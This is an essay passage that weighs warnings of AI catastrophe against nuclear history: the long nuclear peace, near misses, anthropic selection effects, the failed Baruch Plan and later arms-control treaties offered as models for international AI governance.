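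"This is not a marketing stunt," Coxon wrote in the post that TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* quotes. He said that executives and senior researchers express their fears in private but tone them down in the press. His word is not conclusive, but the marketing theory explains some of the evidence badly. Coxon and Geoffrey Hinton both left their jobs before speaking out. Hubinger added that Anthropic has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, an admission unlikely to attract investors. Ball himself points out that the philosopher Nick Bostrom was warning of the danger in 2014, years before AI companies had chatbots like today's to sell.

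Ball's doubts about expertise are harder to answer. Knowing how to build a system doesn't make someone good at predicting what it will do to the world. The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* reported in 2023 that professional "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at predicting events, were more optimistic than AI experts. Superforecasters earned those records mostly on questions that resolve within months or a few years, so their advantage may not extend to predicting extinction. Still, their disagreement makes it hard to treat the AI experts' estimates as settled knowledge.

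Michael Lind, an American political writer, is more concerned about what governments might do in a panic. In *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* (Lind, 2026), he argues that existing laws, with some changes, can deal with any threat from AI. He rejects both self-regulation by the industry and a comprehensive new law, because both treat AI as one thing. "There is no 'one' AI," he writes, only tools that people use in fields such as medicine, commerce and national security, which already have their own rules.

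Covid is an awkward comparison for a sceptic because the disease killed millions of people. A government can overreact to a real danger, so bad lockdown rules would not show that the virus was harmless. Lind's proposal seems reasonable for ordinary harms, such as a medical program that gives dangerous advice. It does not help much with loss of control over AI, because courts usually act after the damage is done and could not undo an extinction.

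### What 77 years without nuclear war show

Tegmark (2015), in *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective*, compares the world's nuclear arsenals to a machine with two knobs. One sets how powerful the explosion will be, and the other sets the probability that the machine goes off in any given year. Nobody can read the second knob, so people can only try to estimate its setting from the fact that the machine has not gone off so far.

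The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, so rival states have had nuclear weapons for 77 years without using them in war. If the yearly risk is *p*, the chance of such a run is

*P*(no war in 77 years) = (1 − *p*)⁷⁷

| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of 77 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% |
| 0.5% | 68% |
| 1% | 46% |
| 2% | 21% |
| 5% | 2% |
| 10% | 0.03% |

These figures count against the view that nuclear war was almost certain. If the yearly risk had been 10%, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for the past 77 years would have been three in ten thousand. Morgenthau probably overestimated how unstable the world was, rather than just being unlucky in his timing.

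The same record is only weak evidence for an annual risk of 0.1% over one of 1%. The chance of peace lasting this long is about 93% at the lower risk and 46% at the higher one, so the record favours the lower figure by about two to one. A reader who thought in 1949 that 1% was three times as likely as 0.1% should still think it more likely today. It would take more than 250 years of peace to favour the lower figure by ten to one.

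Over the next century, a yearly risk of 1% adds up to a 63% chance of nuclear war, whereas 0.1% adds up to about 10%. *Nuclear weapons*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, puts the chance at 20–50%, which corresponds to a yearly risk of roughly 0.2% to 0.7%. The long peace is compatible with that whole range. The charity also cites estimates of the existential risk from nuclear war over the same century, which range from 0.005% to 1%.

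The more certain someone was about the risk of nuclear war beforehand, the less the years of peace should change their estimate. Dynomight (2024), in *Datasets that change the odds you exist*, imagines making an estimate just after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. If a crisis that severe has a 4% chance of happening each year and a 25% chance of escalating to nuclear war, the yearly risk is 1%. After 62 years without a nuclear war, a person who was confident that the risk was very close to 1% should lower their estimate only to 0.986%. A person who thought it might be anywhere from 0% to 5%, with an average of 1%, should lower it to about 0.64%. Dynomight thinks the second person is more reasonable, because international politics is too complicated for anyone to know the odds so precisely.

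The calculation treats every year as equally dangerous, which is certainly wrong. *How to Select Observers* (2020) assumes that the annual risk was higher in the early days of nuclear weapons than at other times. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that existing AI systems could make a war more likely by speeding up escalation and overwhelming leaders with information in a crisis. If so, even a perfect estimate of the past risk would understate the future risk.

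### The near misses

Near misses, incidents that could have led to nuclear war but did not, provide some of the information that a count of peaceful years leaves out. Five come up most often.

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba and blockaded the island. President Kennedy later put the odds of the Soviets going to war at "somewhere between one in three and even". Graves points out in *Time to nuclear Armageddon* that Kennedy never learned that Soviet nuclear weapons had been in Cuba during the crisis. At sea, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The captain is said to have wanted the torpedo readied, until another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, calmed him down.

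The crew's accounts of that day emerged decades later and disagree on how close the captain came to using the weapon. White House recordings from the crisis show Kennedy searching for a way to avoid war, and he privately agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Historians who emphasise this think he and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would probably have made more concessions rather than fight. The greater danger was that someone lower in the chain of command would act without their approval.

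On 9 November 1979 American warning computers displayed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars, which showed no missiles, and recognised the mistake within minutes, though fighter aircraft had already taken off. In a famous story, the president's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was about to wake the president when he heard that the alarm was false. Historians are not sure whether that happened in November 1979 or in June 1980, when a faulty computer chip set off another false alarm.

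On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on high clouds for five American missile launches. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the warning a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved far more missiles. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors would probably have waited for ground radars to confirm the attack, though people often credit him with saving the world.

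Two months later NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83, and the Soviet Union put some of its aircraft on alert. A 1990 American intelligence review, declassified in 2015, treated a serious war scare in Moscow as a real possibility. The historian Simon Miles has since used Soviet-bloc archives to argue that Moscow's leaders never believed an attack was coming.

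In the last of the five incidents, Norwegian and American researchers launched a rocket on 25 January 1995 to study the northern lights. On Russian radar it resembled a missile from an American submarine. Norway had announced the launch, but the message never reached the radar crew, and President Boris Yeltsin's aides activated the briefcase he would have used to order a nuclear strike. Sceptics note that Russia was on good terms with the West and that nobody starts a nuclear war with one missile. The rocket soon flew clear of Russia, and it is doubtful that Yeltsin came close to ordering a strike.

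In the three false alarms, people checked the warning against other evidence or common sense and found it was wrong. This could mean that the safeguards worked, or that they were needed alarmingly often. The Able Archer dispute shows how much the choice between these interpretations depends on what leaders privately believed, which historians find hardest to establish.

The podcaster Julia Galef discussed the problem with the philosopher Toby Ord in 2021, in a conversation that *Nuclear war anthropics* quotes. She would have given many of the near misses a 25% chance of ending in nuclear war. The chance of getting through *n* such incidents is

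*P*(no war) = 0.75ⁿ

If each incident had an average 25% chance of leading to nuclear war, the world had a 24% chance of getting through five incidents and a 6% chance of getting through ten. Galef concluded that her 25% was probably too high. Ord agreed that these estimates are very easy to get wrong, and said that people have written very little about how to make them. If the average chance was 2%, the world had an 82% chance of getting through ten. The near misses therefore rule out the claim that nuclear war was never a real possibility, but they do not give a figure for the yearly risk.

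### What survivors cannot observe

Another explanation for the puzzle is that only survivors can count past catastrophes, which can bias their estimates. This observer selection effect also undermined part of the safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider. Some people conclude from it that survival teaches us nothing. *We live in the luckiest timeline* asserts that we can draw "basically zero insight" about existential risks, since we will only ever be alive in histories where humanity survived.

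Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, worked out how large the bias might be. They were mainly interested in natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and huge volcanic eruptions. Let *P* be the chance that a catastrophe happened in some past period, and *Q* the chance that humanity would survive it. Among the histories that still contain people, the share with a catastrophe in their past is

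*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

If *P* is one half and *Q* is one tenth, this comes to 1 in 11. Survivors who took that share as the true probability would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. The factor grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero. If a type of catastrophe always kills everyone, anyone alive will find none in their past, no matter how likely it was. Ćirković and colleagues therefore say people should put "no confidence" in estimates that rest only on the historical record.

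Nuclear war is different because most versions of it would leave many survivors. Even the worst case in the Rutgers-led study left more than a billion people with enough food. If a nuclear war had happened in, say, 1983, someone could still be alive in 2026 and know about it. *Anthropic Arguments and MAD* suggests that the bias depends on how many people would be alive today if there had been a war, compared with how many are alive without one.

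This lets us recalculate the two-to-one result. Suppose a war would leave a fifth of today's population alive, and you are equally likely to be any of the people alive after the 77 years, across all the ways history might have gone. With a yearly war risk of 1%, 81% of those people would look back on 77 years of peace. With a risk of 0.1%, 98% would. The peace now favours the lower risk by only 1.2 to 1.

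| Population after a nuclear war, compared with today | How strongly the peace favours 0.1% over 1% |
|---|---|
| The same | 2.0 to 1 |
| Half | 1.5 to 1 |
| One fifth | 1.2 to 1 |
| Nobody | 1 to 1 |

On this way of reasoning, the record still counts for something when a war leaves survivors, and for nothing when it kills everyone.

Many philosophers reject that way of reasoning. Stuart Armstrong, in *Anthropics made easy?*, asks whether surviving the Cold War is evidence that it was less dangerous. Five of the seven people he put this to, at or around a conference of effective altruists, wrongly said no. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating on evidence, gives

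*P*(safe | survived) = *P*(safe) × *P*(survived | safe) / *P*(survived)

Humanity was more likely to survive the Cold War if it was safe than if it was dangerous, so learning that humanity survived raises the probability that it was safe. This holds even though everyone who asks how safe it was has survived.

Thomas (2024) gives the fullest reply in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. The bias that Ćirković and colleagues describe is usually compared to fishing with a net that has six-inch holes. The net catches only large fish, so the catch is no evidence about small ones. In Thomas's version, somebody designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, so the large holes are evidence that the pond has no small fish. He argues that the survival of life is similar, because our existence so late in history is evidence that fatal disasters are rare, and this evidence offsets the bias.

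Thomas also imagines a Martian who has watched the Earth from a safe distance. She could have seen humanity die out, so no part of history is hidden from her. Yet she and a human historian would have the same facts about the Earth's past, and he argues that they should reach the same estimate of the danger. On his view, every row of the table should read 2 to 1.

Thomas's argument seems stronger, though the dispute is unresolved. Who is right hardly matters for nuclear war, because evidence of 2 to 1 is already weak. It matters more for catastrophes that would kill everyone, because it determines whether the absence of such catastrophes so far is evidence at all.

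Selection effects are a poor explanation of the near misses in any case. If those incidents had been as dangerous as Galef first thought, there would be many possible histories in which a limited nuclear war happened and billions of people survived to discuss it. *Anthropics doesn't explain why the Cold War stayed Cold* adds that a selection effect does not identify a cause. If a soaked man asks why he is wet, telling him that only wet people ask that question doesn't explain who turned on the sprinkler. Historians similarly want to know what leaders, safeguards and deterrence contributed.

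### Warnings that prevent what they predict

The peace may have lasted partly because people listened to the warnings. A prediction of disaster can turn out false because people act on it. In 1974 chemists warned that gases from spray cans and refrigerators would destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase the gases out, and the ozone layer is recovering, which does not mean the chemists were wrong.

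In explaining the peace, Mueller quotes with approval a *New York Times* editorial that says "Human society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to". People seldom decide to restrain something unless somebody has convinced them that it is dangerous. If societies restrained nuclear weapons on purpose, some of the alarmists on Mueller's list may have helped convince them.

Whether a warning can be excused this way depends on what its author predicted. Morgenthau predicted a nuclear war and wrote that nothing could prevent it, so the absence of one counts against him, whatever the reason. Schell said that people would have to choose, and he forecast disaster only if they chose badly. His forecast is hard to test because nuclear weapons and the danger they pose still exist. Most warnings about AI are also conditional. Hinton and Dario Amodei, for example, say that the risk depends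 on what developers and governments do.

The excuse is too convenient, because any failed prophet can claim that the warning prevented the disaster. A warning deserves credit only if it changed what people did and that change made the disaster less likely. Historians can investigate both for particular campaigns.

In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker worried that warnings can also backfire, because a constant "drumbeat of doom" encourages fatalism. He cited a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, in which most of the respondents who thought their way of life would probably end within a century agreed that the future looked so grim that people should focus on themselves and those they love. *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker’s Chapter “Existential Threats”* objects that the phrase "drumbeat of doom" is misleading. The survey measured opinions, not behaviour,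 and gloomy people may give such answers whether or not anyone has warned them. It is an open question whether warnings of extinction make people more likely to act or to give up.

### Evidence about AI or about forecasters

The absence of nuclear war provides very little direct evidence about AI. The yearly risk of nuclear war depends on warning systems, the judgement of officers like Petrov, and each side's fear of retaliation. None of these determines whether an AI system will escape human control. Deterrence works between states of roughly comparable power, but *AI Survival Stories* doubts that humanity could deter AI systems vastly more powerful than people.

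The peace might still be evidence of a general human ability to manage dangerous technology, but it is only one case, and in some respects an unusually favourable one. After Hiroshima and Nagasaki, nobody needed to argue about whether the weapons worked.

Sceptics have a stronger argument when they treat the failed predictions as evidence about forecasters. Morgenthau was a leading scholar of international relations, yet he was confidently wrong about his own subject. His error should make people trust confident forecasts by AI experts less, since those experts have even less history to draw on.

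Experts have made the opposite mistake too. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, called the idea of getting useful power from atoms "moonshine." Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction within a day or so of reading Rutherford's remark, and twelve years later the United States dropped two atomic bombs. Rutherford's mistake is as good a reason to discount expert reassurance as Morgenthau's is to discount expert alarm.

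A poor record is also a reason to lower an estimate, but not to dismiss it. If a reader decides that alarmed experts overstate the danger by a factor of five, Hubinger's 10% falls to 2%, which is still as high as the limit Scott Aaronson set for himself. To bring the figure down to the risk of a commercial flight, about one in ten million, the reader would have to believe that the experts overstate the danger by a factor of a million. No list of failed predictions could justify so large a correction. That would take an argument about AI itself, like the one the Los Alamos physicists had about nitrogen.

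## The view that nuclear agreements are a model for AI

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear weapons while each had thousands aimed at the other. For people who want governments to restrain AI, this is the most encouraging part of nuclear history. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* cites the missile talks of the 1970s to argue that even bitter rivals can cooperate when their survival is at stake. But the first attempt at nuclear control failed, and the agreements that worked came only after both sides had built large arsenals. Anyone who takes the treaties as a model has to explain how governments could agree on AI sooner.

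### From Bohr to the Acheson-Lilienthal report

The idea of international control is older than the bomb. Niels Bohr, a Danish physicist who had helped explain fission, met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt that August. He urged both leaders to tell the Soviet Union about the Manhattan Project and start negotiating before an arms race began. His memorandum to Roosevelt called for an open exchange of scientific information and some guarantee of common security, but it did not explain how control would work.

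Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, study this period for lessons about AI and similar technologies. They write that Bohr left his meeting with Roosevelt believing he had made an impression, but he mainly came across as a possible security risk. Churchill thought Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes" for discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens.

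Vannevar Bush, who ran the American government's wartime research office, and James Conant reached a similar view from inside the project. In September 1944 they told Secretary of War Henry Stimson that other countries could catch up within four years and that the United States could not keep the world's raw materials to itself. They suggested sharing the science and letting an international organisation carry out inspections.

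Officials began detailed work only after Hiroshima. In January 1946 the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, its second-ranking official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company. J. Robert Oppenheimer taught the other members how atomic energy worked and drafted much of the committee's report, which was finished in March.

The Acheson-Lilienthal report assumed that inspections alone would not be enough. It proposed a UN agency, the Atomic Development Authority, that would own all the world's uranium and thorium and carry out every activity that could lead to a weapon. Countries could still run power plants and do safer kinds of research under licence. A government caught mining uranium would be breaking the agreement whatever it said the uranium was for, so nobody would have to judge its intentions.

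The agency would also spread its plants among several countries in what the report called a "strategic balance". If the arrangement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil, no country would have a large head start. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the plan relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment, so it could work only if Washington and Moscow both wanted it to.

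The plan also had a technical weakness. It proposed to "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in another isotope, which was meant to make the fuel useless for bombs. Other scientists criticised the idea as soon as the report was public, and it has never worked well enough to rely on. The report also left open whether the existing American bombs would be given to the UN or scrapped, probably because its supporters disagreed.

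### The Baruch Plan

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch knew little about atomic energy, but Congress trusted him. He refused to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson-Lilienthal report and insisted on changing it. In a speech on 14 June 1946, he told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with his own plan.

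| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | A survey of each country's atomic resources | A ban on making or using atomic bombs |
| Existing bombs | The United States gives them up in the last stage | Their owners destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Dangerous activities | A UN authority owns or manages them | Governments keep them, and a UN committee watches over compliance |
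| Violations | "Immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly by atomic attack | Each country punishes offenders under its own law |
| Security Council veto | Abolished for atomic matters | Kept |

The main problem with Baruch's version was the order of its steps. The Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium deposits and laboratories at the start, while the United States kept its bombs and went on making more. Washington could then abandon the plan, having learned what it wanted to know. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, made the same complaint at the time. He said that the Soviets held only two cards, American ignorance of their research and of their uranium, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue the game.

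Baruch cared most about the other kind of veto. Each permanent member of the Security Council can block its decisions, so the Soviet Union could have vetoed its own punishment. Baruch wanted to remove that power in atomic matters. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all thought this was not worth fighting over. If a great power broke the treaty and started building bombs, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, and a veto would not stop them. But Baruch had told the American public that removing the veto was essential, which made it hard for him to give up that demand.

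The Gromyko Plan was just as one-sided. It would have required the United States to give up its bombs within months and relied on Stalin's courts to punish Soviet violations. Historians believe Moscow proposed it mostly as propaganda and did not expect Washington to accept it.

At the end of December 1946, the commission voted ten to none for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and everybody understood that the abstentions meant the plan would fail. The UN dissolved the commission in 1952.

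### Why Moscow refused

Stalin had good reasons to reject the plan even if he took it at face value. Inspectors would have learned where his atomic facilities were, which would have helped American bomber crews. Foreigners travelling freely around the country might also have weakened his hold on it. The United States and its allies had a comfortable majority at the UN, and Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any international authority to be "in reality, probably… American".

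Stalin was also fully committed to building the bomb after August 1945, and he does not seem to have feared an arms race. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would never have given up the project, because Stalin knew Truman would not give up his own weapons.

Gromyko was probably right about Truman as well. Many American officials saw the bomb as their answer to the much larger Soviet army, and few worried about an arms race they expected to lead for decades. Baruch's team thought its plan was the most the United States could safely offer, and preferred no agreement to a weaker one. Just over two weeks after Baruch's speech, the US Navy began Operation Crossroads, the bomb tests that had worried Percy Bridgman.

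Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better diplomacy would not have saved the plan. They think it could have succeeded only in very different circumstances, such as if Stalin had died in 1945 or the two countries had had roughly equal forces. Their evidence is better for Washington than for Moscow, where historians have had less access to the archives, and they caution that they studied only one case. Even so, each obstacle they list could have defeated the plan by itself.

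### Openings and secrets

Zaidi and Dafoe find it surprising that in 1946 the only country with atomic bombs officially proposed handing them over to an international body, an idea that would have seemed absurd a few years earlier. They attribute the proposal to the shock of the bomb and a widespread feeling, after two world wars, that ordinary politics had failed. A frightening new technology can briefly make governments willing to consider proposals they would normally dismiss.

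Such an opportunity can pass quickly. In February 1946 newspapers revealed that Soviet spies had sought atomic secrets in North America, and support for sharing anything with Moscow fell. Relations were also worsening over Iran, Turkey and eastern Europe. By mid-1946 Truman's administration was negotiating mainly so that the Soviet Union would be blamed for the talks' failure. In 1947 Oppenheimer, who had drafted the original plan, asked the American delegate to withdraw from the talks.

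Some of the plan's support was always shallow. Stimson came to support international control just before he retired, when doing so could no longer harm his career. Zaidi and Dafoe half-seriously suggest that reformers should look for officials about to leave office. The public was undecided too. In September 1945, about 70% of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, although 90% thought other countries would soon have it anyway.

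Zaidi and Dafoe's other lesson is that secrecy gave great influence to the few people who had the facts. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. He was relying partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's high-grade uranium, so hardly anyone could check his reasoning. Bush, Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard disagreed with him, but the project's rules kept them from arguing openly. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

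Even the American armed forces did not know how many atomic bombs they had. A war plan from January 1946 called for 196 when the country owned only a handful. Truman was visibly shocked when he learned the true number in 1947. He might have bargained differently if he had known earlier how small his advantage was, though that is a guess.

Secrecy did not keep nuclear technology from spreading. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed information from the Manhattan Project to Moscow. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews the work of Toby Ord, who concludes that even security as tight as Los Alamos's would not keep an AI project far ahead of its rivals. He therefore advises developers not to put off safety research until just before they build very powerful systems, when they may have little time left for it.

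Secrecy sometimes helps diplomacy. Zaidi and Dafoe give the example of Richard Nixon's opening to China, and another is Kennedy's private promise in 1962 to remove missiles from Turkey. But those secrets concerned offers that would have embarrassed the leaders making them, whereas Groves's secrecy kept officials from understanding the technology they were trying to control. Officials could face a similar problem with AI if the companies building the most capable systems are the only ones who know what those systems can do.

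### What the later treaties traded

After 1946, governments stopped trying to put the whole technology under one authority and sought narrower agreements. The main practical lesson of this change for superintelligence, according to Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026), is that a single powerful monopoly may be much less feasible than limited rules that target particular dangers. The nuclear record supports that view, although it took a long time to build up.

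The first important bargain was the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed ten months after the Cuban missile crisis. The treaty banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. Earlier talks on banning every test had stalled because underground explosions were hard to tell from earthquakes, and the two sides could not agree on how many inspections to allow. The negotiators therefore left out underground tests and banned only the kinds that each side could detect from outside the other's borders.

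The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 was a trade between countries with the bomb and countries without it. Five states (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons but promised not to help others get them. The other countries that joined promised never to build any and to accept inspections of their civilian nuclear material. In return, they gained access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the five to negotiate towards disarmament.

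Washington and Moscow shared an interest in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes a tacit partnership between them that began in the mid-1960s, when both expected many more countries to acquire the weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required little sacrifice from either, because it let them keep their existing arsenals.

The United States and the Soviet Union next agreed to limit their own arsenals. In 1972 the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced a freeze on the number of long-range missile launchers, and a companion treaty restricted defences against missiles. They limited defences because each side feared that the other might strike first and then use its defences to stop the missiles fired in return.

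The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 was the first to abolish a whole class of nuclear missiles, those launched from the ground with a range of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, because the Soviet Union had more. In exchange, the United States removed missiles from western Europe that could have reached Soviet territory within minutes. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaties (START) then cut the long-range forces.

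| Treaty | Main limit | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | No nuclear tests in the air, in space or under water | In force, but France and China never joined |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | No new nuclear states | In force, but North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
| SALT I, 1972 | A freeze on long-range missile launchers, and limits on missile defences | The freeze lapsed in 1977, and the United States left the defence treaty in 2002 |
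| INF, 1987 | No ground-launched missiles of intermediate range | The United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating |
| START I, 1991 | 6,000 long-range warheads each, by the treaty's counting rules | Expired in 2009 |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each | Expired in February 2026 |

### What the treaties achieved

The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959. The total peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986 and has since fallen by more than four fifths, to roughly 12,000. That is still nearly three times as many as the Rutgers-led team assumed in the largest war it modeled.

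The bomb has also spread more slowly than experts feared. In 1963 Kennedy said that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. According to Asterisk, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, listed eight countries that might acquire them by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Only China and Israel had them by then. India tested a device in 1974, and South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them. The other four never built any. Pakistan and North Korea, which were not on McNamara's list, are now among the world's nine nuclear states.

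Treaties are only partly responsible for these numbers. The test ban moved explosions underground but did not make them less frequent, and the United States carried out more than half of its tests after signing. The ban did reduce fallout, and the carbon-14 that the tests had added to the air began to decline soon afterwards.

The NPT was weak at first. France, China, India, Israel, Pakistan, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil all stayed out, and Asterisk compares the young treaty to a white picket fence. The United States had promised to defend West Germany and Japan, which gave them another reason not to build bombs. In the 1970s American pressure helped stop programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. The treaty probably made such pressure easier, since a government that had signed it would break its word by building a bomb. But nobody can say how many nuclear states there would have been without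 the treaty.

The deepest cuts in warheads came as the Cold War was ending. In 1991 George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each announced, without negotiating a treaty, that they would withdraw thousands of short-range weapons. Better relations made both the treaties and the cuts possible, so it is hard to tell how much the treaties themselves contributed to the cuts. Still, the first three treaties in the table came at times of deep hostility, and the superpowers kept to most of their terms, which is the best evidence that rivals can reach agreements before their relations improve.

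Governments that want to copy nuclear arms control for AI would be copying a system they have allowed to decay. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. For the first time in decades, no treaty limits the two largest arsenals, and China is expanding its own. The Trump administration promised a "new era" of arms control that would include more countries, but by September it had not engaged constructively with either Russia or China, according to Kimball's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026).

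### What AI proposals borrow

Hatz reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about governing AI. Several borrow the bargain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Emery-Xu and two colleagues propose an "NPT+", under which only a limited number of states would have the most advanced AI. Those states would accept rules on how they used it and share the benefits with everyone else.

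Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" takes its name from Atoms for Peace, the programme that President Eisenhower announced in 1953 to share civilian nuclear technology. It proposes that member states regulate their own most advanced AI, spread its benefits widely, and work together to keep essential inputs, above all specialised chips, from countries that stay outside. Like the NPT, the plan offers countries access to technology in return for restraint and withholds it from those that refuse.

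The boldest proposals would give an international body a monopoly over the most dangerous work, an idea that goes back to Acheson and Lilienthal. Emery-Xu and colleagues also revive it. They admit that it would require governments to give up a great deal of sovereignty and that no modern institution has comparable powers, but they think the technology may make it necessary.

Each of these proposals shares a problem with the nuclear plan it is modeled on. A club of advanced states that rations AI to the rest of the world would invite the complaint India has made about the NPT since 1968, that it permanently divides countries into haves and have-nots. The complaint might be stronger for AI, because advanced AI could be useful in almost every industry, while nuclear power was only one way to make electricity. An international monopoly would require the leading country to agree to give up its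 lead.

Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, argues that nuclear-style governance may suit AI that poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that can be monitored and controlled. AI that poses little risk could have loose rules like those of the internet. This sensibly narrows the claim, because it applies the nuclear model to a few very expensive systems and leaves ordinary software alone. The model would no longer fit if dangerous systems became cheap to build.

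Other specialists favor more modest measures. In February 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, which Manhattan Project scientists founded in 1945, brought together more than 60 experts to discuss what AI policy could learn from the nuclear age. The federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which lists policy options from that meeting, recommends building norms and confidence step by step and warns against assuming that governments can easily create an AI version of the non-proliferation system. The participants also doubted that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear material, would be a suitable template.

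Hatz thinks the comparison is worth making even if none of the old institutions fits. A failed plan can teach people what to avoid, and the fact that serious officials once proposed international ownership of uranium makes it easier to discuss equally ambitious ideas today. This is true and makes the Baruch Plan worth studying, but it is a modest defence because it gives no reason to expect the next plan to succeed.

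### How far governments have gone

By December 2026 the governments with the most advanced AI had agreed to talk and had endorsed a principle or two, but had not accepted any limit on what they or their companies may build. The clearest principle is the one Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on in November 2024, that AI must never replace human judgement in decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Shanahan (2025), a retired American general, welcomes their agreement in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* but points out that it is not binding. Kimball adds that countries have not agreed on definitions or on any way to hold each other to the principle.

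After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, Axios reported that the United States had announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The nearest nuclear precedent for the channel is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. The hotline did not limit any weapons, but the two governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty less than two months later.

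The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary, but the columnist Catherine Thorbecke noted in *The AI arms race has a new front* that he did not describe any. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Voice of America reported that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. None of the written statements from the talks mentioned that agreement.

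Britain wants to involve more countries. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. His office said in a statement, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, that Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. Other governments have yet to negotiate its text.

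All of this is closer to the position in early 1946 than to the NPT or START. Moscow and Washington had by then agreed to set up a commission, and both said they favoured control. They agreed easily on that principle, but the talks broke down over who would have to give up what, and when.

### Does vulnerability have to come first?

*Insights from nuclear history for AI governance*, a 2025 study by Boudreaux and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, offers an explanation of why the Baruch Plan failed and the NPT succeeded. As Hatz reports, they argue that the NPT became possible only once each superpower could devastate the other and both saw an advantage in stopping the bomb from spreading further. The Baruch Plan had come too early. Moscow saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and Boudreaux and colleagues expect rivals to find any AI proposal that locks in one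 country's lead just as unfair.

Countries that are behind do sometimes accept unequal agreements. The NPT locked in the lead of five countries over everyone else, and most of the world signed it. The countries without the bomb accepted this because they got something in return, many had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them, and they did not want their neighbours to have the bomb either. The Soviet Union also signed the test ban when the United States had about seven times as many warheads. But a country is unlikely to accept an agreement that leaves it at the mercy of its main rival, as the Baruch Plan would have left the Soviet Union.

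The first part is more convincing. The superpowers signed treaties limiting their own forces only after each could do the other terrible damage. By then extra warheads had little value, because either side could already destroy the other after being attacked. Zaidi and Dafoe see no similar point at which further advances in AI would bring little benefit. If each improvement brings more wealth and military power, whoever expects to win will always have a lot to lose by stopping.

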